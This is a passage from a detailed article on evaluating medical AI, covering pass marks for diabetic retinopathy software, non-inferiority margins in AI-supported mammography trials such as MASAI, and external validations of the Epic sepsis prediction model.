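| 2 | 124 | 2,480 |
| 5 | 208 | 4,160 |
| 10 | 336 | 6,720 |

The tester must choose a row before the test starts, because testing until the results look good enough would give bad software extra chances to pass.

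The smallest test needs only 59 cases, but it is unreliable. Software that misses 1% of cases, far better than the limit, has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 and failing. If the hospital tests it on 208 cases and allows up to five misses, the same software passes 98% of the time.

Proof for each subgroup requires screening many more people. If a group makes up a tenth of the people screened, finding 59 cases in it at 5% prevalence means screening about 11,800 people in total. Requiring a separate proof for each of five groups also makes good software more likely to fail by chance. The software that misses 1% of cases would pass all five no-miss tests only about 5% of the time.

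The IDx-DR trial was far too small to show whether sensitivity differs by race. Its analysis found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, and perhaps three of them had the disease, so the trial provides almost no information about sensitivity in Asian patients.

### Images that the software cannot read

The 87.2% sensitivity leaves out people for whom the software gave no answer. Of the 852 participants with a reference diagnosis, 33 had images that the software rejected, even after repeated attempts and drops to widen the pupils. Ten of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy, which brings the number of people with that level of disease to 208.

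The outcome for those ten would depend on the clinic. The FDA's labelling requires staff to retest or refer anyone without a result. With the same software, 183 of the 208 (88%) reach a specialist if staff refer all ten, but only 173 (83%) do if staff send them home, which makes the service's false-negative rate 17%.

A further 40 people had no reference diagnosis. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results assuming the software was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. The lower end of the interval, 76.7%, was still above the 75% the trial had to rule out, but the estimate was no longer above 85%.

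Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, studied nurses who used Google's retinopathy software in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because the rooms were too bright for good photographs. A strict quality check like this protects the accuracy figure, since the software grades only clear images, but it meant that patients without a result had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day.

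### Eight products in the English programme

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test of fixed marks so far. The researchers invited the makers of 25 products to take part. Eight agreed, and these did not include the maker of IDx-DR. The researchers ran all eight products on the same images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, none of which had been used to train the software.

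In England, the software would have a different job from IDx-DR's. A human grader currently looks at every set of images and passes any abnormal or unreadable sets, along with a random 10% of the normal ones, to a second grader. The software would sort the images first, so that people could concentrate on those it flagged.

The table gives the results, measured against the programme's final human grade. "Referable" disease is disease that English graders refer for specialist assessment, and proliferative retinopathy is its most advanced form.

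| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | The same, counting unreadable images as cases | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 99.5% | 30.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 60.2% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 92.3% | 97.5% | 39.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 83.5% | 95.8% | 74.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 83.0% | 98.7% | 56.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 97.1% | 80.9% |
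| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 96.8% | 86.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 97.7% | 75.4% |

Six of the eight products beat the English mark of 85% for sensitivity, but only Remidio also beats the mark of 80% for specificity. None meets both of IDx-DR's figures. The English specificity mark exists to limit needless hospital referrals, but a false alarm from this software would only send the images to a human grader, so these results don't show that seven or eight of the products are unfit.

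The third column shows the opposite fault to the one in Thailand. Some products cleared images that human graders considered unreadable. When the researchers count those images as cases the software should have flagged, only three products keep their sensitivity above 85%.

A single mark also doesn't show which cases the software misses. About three-quarters of the referable cases were mild retinopathy with signs of disease in the macula, so these dominate the overall score. Retmarker has the lowest overall sensitivity and fails the mark, but it found slightly more of the proliferative cases than EyeCheckup, which passes easily. OphtAI also passes, but it found the fewest proliferative cases. The English standards for graders contain no separate mark for proliferative disease, although missing it is much more dangerous than missing the milder cases. Few misses were urgent, however, and among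 18,887 people with referable disease and good eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 who needed an urgent referral.

An algorithm can also pass overall without passing for every ethnic group. DRISTi's overall sensitivity was 87.2%, but it was 91.0% for white patients and 83.9% for Black patients. Rudnicka and colleagues found that differences between ethnic groups were small for the more severe grades, and that most of the variation came from milder cases. They could tell because they had planned for about 200,000 visits. Although only about 1% of visits involved proliferative disease, that was enough to estimate sensitivity for it closely in each of the three main ethnic groups.

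The researchers also tested adding a rule independent of the software. Graders in the programme know how well each patient can see, so the researchers counted anyone with visual acuity of 6/12 or worse as needing a human grader. Sensitivity then ranged from 87% to 99%, putting all eight products above the 85% pass mark, including two that had failed without the rule. Their models had not changed. The rule also increased graders' work, as the lowest share of visits going to a grader rose from 23% to 35%.

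### Marks agreed by vote

Where nobody has run large trials, experts sometimes agree on a figure instead. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, published in August 2026, sets performance targets for software that supports bowel examinations done with a swallowed camera. Its task force, which included patients' representatives and an ethicist, used the Delphi method, in which members vote in rounds and revise statements that fail. A statement needed more than 80% support to pass. The task force set both a minimum and an aspirational value for some of the software's tasks.

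One statement requires software to predict correctly, in at least 85% of cases, whether the examination will succeed, and sets 90% as the goal. Every voter agreed in the first round. The task force says the range balances missed diagnoses against efficient use of resources, but gives no calculation. A model tested on 401 patients in the Scottish Highlands was not accurate enough for clinical use.

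Another requirement concerns software that selects patients for the capsule because they are unlikely to have serious bowel disease. It must have an NPV of at least 95%, which one existing algorithm had already exceeded. This requirement is weak because, if 5% of the candidates have serious disease, a program that classifies everyone as unlikely to have it has an NPV of exactly 95%. The task force adds that sensitivity and specificity should support safe use, but it gives no figures for either in this task.

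The task force describes its values as benchmarks for research, not as definitive requirements for adoption. That caution is sensible, but the statements themselves present both marks as conditions for accepting software in clinical practice. Readers who see only the percentages may well treat them as settled, as developers have done with 85%.

### One number for every clinic

A developer who commits to a fixed pass mark in advance cannot decide afterwards that the result was close enough. A hospital can also understand the mark without repeating the statistical analysis, and apply it to every product on offer.

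The comparison is fair only if the conditions match, however, and often they don't. The American trial counted ETDRS level 35 as disease, while England classes it as mild and doesn't refer it unless the macula is affected. An 85% sensitivity therefore refers to different patients in the two countries. The evaluation of MONA reports a sensitivity of 100% for referable retinopathy, compared with 84.2% in London. In that evaluation, an experienced nurse took all the photographs and retina specialists supplied the reference grades. Both results may be accurate for their settings, but a hospital that saw only the 100% figure would expect a much higher sensitivity than it should.

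A fixed pass mark can also become outdated. In north-east London, about 12% of visits involved referable disease. At that rate, software that just met the 85% mark would miss about 1,800 cases per 100,000 visits, whereas NEC's would miss about 160. But NEC's software would send 74% of visits to a human grader, compared with 23% for MONA's. The best choice depends on how many graders a service has and how serious it considers a missed case to be. An 85% pass mark may appear to settle that choice, but it doesn't. One alternative is to set the limit relative to current practice, as breast screening trials do.

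British policy already requires screening software to be effective and cost-effective as well as accurate. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) advises ministers and the NHS on screening, and its external review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), considered whether software should replace the first human grader. The reviewers concluded that some products met the committee's criteria on accuracy, but that the criteria on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness were not met. EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC matched human graders on sensitivity, including across age and ethnic groups, but had lower specificity. The evidence on how the software affects patients and staff came from Spain and the United States, and the reviewers found no British study of its cost-effectiveness.

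In May 2026, the UK NSC (2026) still did not recommend automated grading, but it opened a consultation on the review's suggestion that the NHS test the better products in live services. The consultation closed on 3 August. Scotland and Portugal already use software as the first grader. In the United States, IDx-DR works without a human grader, and more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to its manufacturer (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*).

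## Breast cancer screening: how much worse than current practice is acceptable

Breast screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to find cancers before they cause symptoms. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists look at every set of images. If the images look suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, who spend most of their reading time on normal images, so programmes would like software to take over some of the work.

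The main trials of this software compare it with current practice rather than with a fixed pass mark like the 85% in eye screening. The software is allowed to do slightly worse, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin, which researchers set before they know the results. Suppose double reading finds 600 cancers in every 100,000 women and the margin is 10%. AI-supported reading passes if the trial shows, usually with 97.5% confidence, that it finds at least 540. An estimate of 590 would pass in a very large trial but fail in a small one, because the small trial's estimate is less precise.

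### Interval cancers

Researchers running a screening trial cannot count missed cancers straight away, because clinics do not biopsy women they have cleared. The researchers instead wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

Many interval cancers do not result from a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). They found nothing abnormal in the other 82, even in hindsight. Counting interval cancers also leaves out some real misses, because a missed slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening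 round, when finding it counts as a success.

Despite these faults, interval cancers work well for comparing two groups in a randomised trial. Cancers that no reader could have seen should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in interval cancer rates suggests that one group's mammograms were read more accurately.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, was the first to randomise women between AI-supported and ordinary screening. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and early results. The trial ran at four sites in south-west Sweden, which screen most women every 18 months to two years. Only 0.2% of the women who attended opted out. After the radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned them to AI-supported reading or ordinary double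 reading. The woman and the radiographer did not know which, but the radiologists did.

In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after reading the unmarked images. They were told to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the software failed to give a score, as it did for 306 women, the images went to ordinary double reading.

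Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI." They expected this to reduce false alarms on images with low scores and missed cancers on images with high ones. They also warn that radiologists may come to rely on the software too much once trials have shown it to be safe.

The team checked safety after about 80,000 women had joined. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women.

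| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety check** | | |
| Women analysed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **Final analysis** | | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software cut the number of readings by 44%. Of the 244 cancers found in the AI group, 208 were in the 7% of women with a score of 10.

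Under the safety check's own limit, the team could have halted the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the 5 it expected from double reading. That would have meant 200 fewer cancers found per 100,000 women, so the limit was useful for stopping a dangerous trial but is little help in deciding what is acceptable in routine care. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 for double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that this difference was not statistically significant and that the team presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

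The trial's main test allowed the AI group up to 20% more interval cancers than the control group. The AI group had 0.88 times as many, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the upper end of that interval was below 1.20. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval also includes ratios above 1. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 centimetres or spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

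These results all describe the whole arrangement, including the software, the 16 radiologists and the meetings where pairs of them settled difficult cases. An advantage of testing against interval cancers is that a hospital learns how many cancers get past the service, which it could not work out from the software's sensitivity alone. But a hospital with less experienced readers or another make of X-ray machine cannot assume the same result, because MASAI used one reading centre, one type of machine and one AI system.

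### What a 20% margin allows

The margin allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women, which is 20 per cent of 1.76 per 1,000. The confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer to 32 more.

Lång and colleagues justify the 20% in one sentence, saying they considered "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers." They give no calculation, but their figures allow a rough one. AI-supported reading saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women. At the 50 readings an hour they assume, that is about 1,840 hours. Accepting the full margin would therefore mean accepting one more interval cancer for every 52 hours of radiologists' time saved. A programme that cannot find enough radiologists might think this reasonable, because the alternative could be to screen fewer women, but somebody should still have to argue for it openly.

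The margin also looks larger when compared with the benefit of the second reader. Researchers who run drug trials usually try to set the margin well below the benefit of the existing treatment, because otherwise a useless drug could pass. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or 44 per 100,000. If fewer than 35 of those 44 would have appeared as interval cancers without a second reader, a hospital could switch to single reading without any software and stay within the margin.

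The limit is looser still if we count only the interval cancers that a reader could have caught. If 31% of the control group's interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, as in the Swiss study, that is about 0.55 per 1,000. An extra 0.35 per 1,000, all of them visible, would increase these preventable misses by nearly two-thirds. The Swiss proportion may not hold in Sweden, so this is only a rough estimate.

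On the other hand, the trial was hard to pass. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By a standard approximation, 84 in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval above 1.20. The AI group therefore needed about 10% fewer interval cancers than the double-reading group to show that it did not have 20% more. If the two methods were equally good, a trial of this size would pass only about a quarter of the time. Lång and colleagues expected at least an 80% chance of success, but they do not state the true ratio they assumed.

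The same margin is much easier to meet in a larger trial. A trial of 1.4 million women might find 10% more interval cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.19. The software would then count as non-inferior even though it was statistically significantly worse than current practice. Readers need to know the margin and the confidence interval to interpret a headline that calls software "non-inferior".

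### Stockholm, Germany and Britain

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, Dembrower and colleagues used a different measure. They would accept one radiologist with AI software finding up to 15% fewer cancers at screening than two radiologists. The trial's protocol, *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), describes the software as an independent reader. Two radiologists and the software assessed the same women's images, so the trial did not need to randomise anyone. One radiologist with the software found 261 cancers among 55,581 women, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

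Although a 15% margin is smaller than MASAI's 20%, it would have allowed a loss of about 67 screen-detected cancers per 100,000 women. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some cancers that a reader misses are found at the next screening round and never become interval cancers. Counting detected cancers gives an answer within months instead of years, but software can pass by finding many harmless cancers while missing some dangerous ones.

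The trial also tested the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the software's results, and that a high enough software score sent the images to a consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared them. This arrangement found more cancers than double reading, but it does not reduce the number of readings by radiologists.

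*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports Germany's PRAIM study, which observed AI software in ordinary use at 12 screening sites, with about 460,000 women. The German programme requires two independent readers and sometimes a consensus conference. The software labelled some images as normal and alerted radiologists if they cleared an image it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The study is more than four times the size of MASAI and involved many more radiologists. However, radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so they may have used it more often for certain kinds of patient. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but only those they had measured.

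In Britain, a 2021 review for the UK NSC concluded that the evidence was too weak to judge how accurate AI would be in a screening programme. In February 2025 the government announced EDITH, a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and to test whether one radiologist with AI can do the work of two. British results are important because the Swedish margin does not transfer directly. Britain invites women for screening every three years, so interval cancers have longer to appear, and a 20% increase would affect more women.

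### Weighing a missed cancer against a false recall

A limit on misses leaves open how many healthy women a programme should recall to find one more cancer. Suppose that missing a cancer is *W* times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and that a particular woman has a probability *p* of cancer. Recalling her is worthwhile if the expected harm of clearing her, *p* × *W*, is greater than the expected harm of recalling her, 1 − *p*. This gives:

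> recall if *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *W*)

If missing one cancer is as harmful as 49 false recalls, the threshold for recall is a 2% risk of cancer. Among 50 women at that risk, one has cancer and 49 do not, so the harm of recalling none of them equals the harm of recalling them all. The 2% applies only to borderline cases, and the average risk among recalled women is much higher. In MASAI's AI group, 28% of recalled women had cancer.

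Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), most of whom work at the FDA, apply this reasoning in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* to software that removes low-risk mammograms before a radiologist sees them. They use a weight of 162 for the United States, from an earlier study, and estimate 111 for Europe. These weights correspond to recall thresholds of about 0.6% and 0.9%.

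The researchers assumed that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance, and calculated which weights would make current recall rates the right ones. They did not ask women or doctors for the weights. This is another way of using current practice as the standard. If American radiologists recall many women because they fear lawsuits, the weights will reflect that fear as if it were a judgement about women's health.

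Fan and colleagues needed a weight because such software improves one measure and worsens another. In a simulation with past mammograms, removing images can only lower the numbers of cancers found and false recalls. They used data from a Norwegian study with a recall rate of 3.2% and a detection rate of 0.61%. The following table converts the results into changes per 100,000 mammograms.

| Share that the software removes | Fewer recalls | Fewer cancers found | False recalls avoided per cancer lost |
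|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 600 | 10 | 59 |
| 50% | 1,100 | 30 | 36 |
| 70% | 2,000 | 80 | 24 |

Removing 30% of the mammograms avoids about 59 false recalls for each cancer lost, so it is slightly better than reading them all with a weight of 49 and worse with a weight of 111. The 59 is imprecise because the published rates are rounded. Removing half or more is worse with either weight. The trade-off becomes less favourable as the software removes more mammograms, because it has to remove ones with higher scores.

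None of this assigns a value to radiologists' time. Fan and colleagues suggest that a small loss might be worth the reduction in reading, but their formula cannot show how large a loss would be acceptable. They also assume radiologists would read the remaining images exactly as before, but a radiologist who knows the easy cases have been removed will probably recall more of the remaining patients.

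### Safe zones and the grey zone

A programme could let the software decide only where it is reliable. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this the Safety-Aware ROC method. An ROC curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

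The method works in four steps:

1. Clinicians choose the lowest NPV they will accept for cases that the software clears alone, and the lowest positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) for cases it escalates alone.
2. A program goes through every score in the hospital's past data and finds the highest cut-off below which the cleared cases meet the NPV target. These cases form the rule-out safe zone.
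3. It finds the lowest cut-off above which the flagged cases meet the other target. These form the rule-in safe zone.
4. Everything in between is the grey zone, which goes to a human.

Stricter targets shrink the safe zones and leave more examinations for people to read. The researchers tested two FDA-cleared mammography programs on the same 1,000 examinations, of which 400 showed cancer. The first program had the better AUC, 0.928 against 0.882, and left fewer cases in the grey zone when the targets were below 95%. But with a target of 100%, which meant that no examination showing cancer could be ruled out, the first program ruled out only 167 examinations, while the second ruled out 290.

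This happens because the AUC depends on how all the cases rank, whereas a 100% target depends on the lowest-scoring cancer. A program can rank almost every case well and still give one cancer a very low score. Kim and colleagues describe the first program as operationally less safe for this kind of screening. "Less useful" would be more exact, because neither program cleared a cancer at its own cut-off, and they differed in how much work each could take over at that standard.

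The reversal is a good reason not to buy software on AUC alone, but the numbers are fragile because each cut-off depends on a single mammogram. One more cancer with a low score could reverse the order again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds near 100% rely on very few cases. Even if the team had fixed the second program's cut-off in advance, finding no cancers among 290 cleared cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

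Prevalence is a bigger problem. Cancer was present in 40% of the test examinations, but in MASAI only about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the following two years. At that prevalence, software could meet an NPV target of 99% by clearing everyone, as with the target for colon capsules. Kim and colleagues did simulate lower prevalences, and they say that hospitals need to set the zones with realistic local data.

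The target also applies to the zone as a whole. Suppose the zone contains 10,000 women, of whom 1,000 have scores just below the cut-off. If 50 of those 1,000 have cancer and none of the other 9,000 do, the zone's NPV is 99.5%, but the women near the cut-off have a 5% risk, well above the 2% at which recall would be worthwhile.

MASAI's scores show what a rule-out zone might look like in real screening. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, a single radiologist recalled 259 and found six cancers. Clearing these women automatically would have missed about 15 screen-detected cancers per 100,000 women in the AI group and avoided 42 false recalls for each cancer missed. At a weight of 49, that is slightly too few to justify automatic clearance. But the radiologist spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer found, twice the 52 hours per interval cancer that the trial's margin implies.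 Whether automatic clearance is justified therefore depends on whether radiologists' time counts, and six cancers are too few to settle the question.

### Current practice as the standard

Current practice may be poor. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. In MASAI, double reading had a sensitivity of 73.8%, and both of the trial's groups would fail the 85% mark from eye screening. But that mark might be out of reach for anyone who reads mammograms, since many interval cancers leave no visible sign. A relative limit is based on what the service already achieves, but it is looser for weaker programmes. A country with twice as many interval cancers would allow twice as many extra ones.

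Successive margins can also add up. Suppose a programme replaces double reading with software that results in 20% more interval cancers, then replaces that software twice, each time with a product 20% worse than the last. The interval cancer rate would rise from 1.76 to 3.04 per 1,000 women, an increase of 73%, although each product was within its margin. This worst case is very unlikely, because a product that is truly 20% worse has only about a 1 in 40 chance of passing each trial. Three successive increases of 5% are more plausible and would add about 28 interval cancers per 100,000 women.

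A programme that has given up double reading cannot compare each new product with the original double reading, because it no longer has a double-read group. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions of the software on them and check the scores against the known outcomes. This would catch a version that gives low scores to known cancers, but it would not show how radiologists respond to the new scores.

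A newer version may also improve only at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, which matters less than recognising those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one program. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, the figure barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0% for the older version.

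Neither kind of limit deals with overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without any benefit, yet her cancer counts as a successful detection in the trial. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, AI-supported reading in the full MASAI trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading found 5.0, a difference of 140 per 100,000. Interval cancers fell by only about 21 per 100,000. The other 119 or so could be cancers that the software found one screening round early, or they could be overdiagnosed.

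Sensitivity cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it rises with every extra cancer found at screening, harmful or not. Even with as many interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of about 78%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement over double reading therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers.

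The expert panel believes that the extra detection is a real benefit, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. At the safety check, however, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some cancers of this kind never spread, which gives some reason to doubt the benefit. Lång and colleagues raise this concern themselves, noting that older detection software found more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones.

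Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous or harmless. If the software finds dangerous cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in the following rounds than those in the control group. If they do not, many of the extra cancers were probably harmless.

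## Sepsis alerts: why a model's score does not settle whether care is safe

The Swedish breast screening trial tested the software together with the radiologists who used it. American hospitals adopted software for predicting sepsis without a trial of that kind. Hundreds of them were using the best-known product, the Epic Sepsis Model, before outside researchers had thoroughly checked even the model on its own. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals.

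Every 15 minutes, the Epic model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. Unlike the AI Clinician, it does not recommend a dose. The alert is meant to get patients treated sooner, because those who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die. A correct alert can therefore fail to help if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

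### The Michigan study

Epic released the first version in 2018. It had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. With the threshold at 6, the results were:

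| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Its negative predictive value was 94.6%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 93.4%.

In the study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly. These are the patients an alert could have helped most, but the model raised alerts in 38 stays for every one of them. Clinicians had already acted in most of the other sepsis cases it found.

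Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to two of Epic's development choices. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

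A later study from the same university supports this explanation. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the researchers suspected some of the model's inputs encode doctors' suspicions. For example, a patient usually gets a blood culture only when somebody already thinks an infection is likely. According to an opinion article, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), the model scored 87% at identifying high-risk patients over the whole stay, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. These appear to be AUC figures, in which case guessing would score 50%.

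### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at the Michigan team's threshold of 6. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, describe 6 as the threshold Epic recommended. They studied two emergency departments that used it. Across 145,885 visits, the model found 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and its median warning time was 0 minutes.

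A higher threshold also delays the alert, because a rising score takes longer to reach it. EHRIntelligence reports a comparison at five hospitals in which the Epic model, at thresholds of 8 to 10, was more specific than older scoring systems but missed more cases and gave later warnings than two of them. Epic responded that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Epic's two replies are consistent, since a rapid response team and a ward nurse need different things from an alert, but they don't provide a single figure for how well the model works.

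Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients, which associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Epic was responding to a measurement of the model with a claim about the outcome of care, and both could be true. A hospital that introduces an alert often trains its staff and gives antibiotics sooner at the same time, and those changes might help patients even if the alerts were poor.

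### The second version

The 2021 results no longer apply to hospitals that have upgraded to the rebuilt model Epic released in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the rebuilt model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 visits and stays in four US health systems. It beat the old version at every site and every threshold, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases.

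| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

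The Michigan deployment has the worst AUC of the four and the longest warning. The model probably does best on patients who arrive at the emergency department with sepsis already developing. These patients are easier to recognise, but doctors also recognise them soon after the model does. Sepsis that develops days into a complicated stay is harder to predict, but an alert can give doctors more warning. A hospital that ranked these four deployments by AUC would therefore put the one with the most useful warnings last.

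The figures in the last row of the table depend on the hospital's laboratory as well as the model. The new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Finding 60% of the remaining cases means finding about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Eye screening had the same problem with photographs that the software could not read.

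Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study deaths. Their definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded the most serious misses, in which nobody ever treated the patient's sepsis.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's measured performance can depend heavily on whether it is judged per stay or per hour. The researchers ran the new version silently at three hospitals near Boston, over 31,951 stays. When they judged the model once per stay, by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86. But nurses see more than one score per stay, so the researchers also took each hour in turn and checked whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. On that basis the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

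Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after staff dismiss one. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute after every alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early alert that counts as false, and the mute then hides the alert that would have come at the right time.

This probably overstates the damage. The simulation counts an early alert on a patient who develops sepsis ten hours later as an error, but in practice the alert might have led a nurse to watch that patient more closely. The Boston hospitals also used the untuned version, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged individual scores over 12 hours. Still, the drop from 0.62 to 0.53 came from a setting in the alert system, with no change to the model.

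### TREWS and the speed of the response

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with much more input from the people who would use it. At one hospital, for example, the developers responded to clinicians' feedback by holding back the alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, over two years at five hospitals, the system raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, about 7%, compared with 18% of stays at Michigan. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts, 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours. Sensitivity was 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

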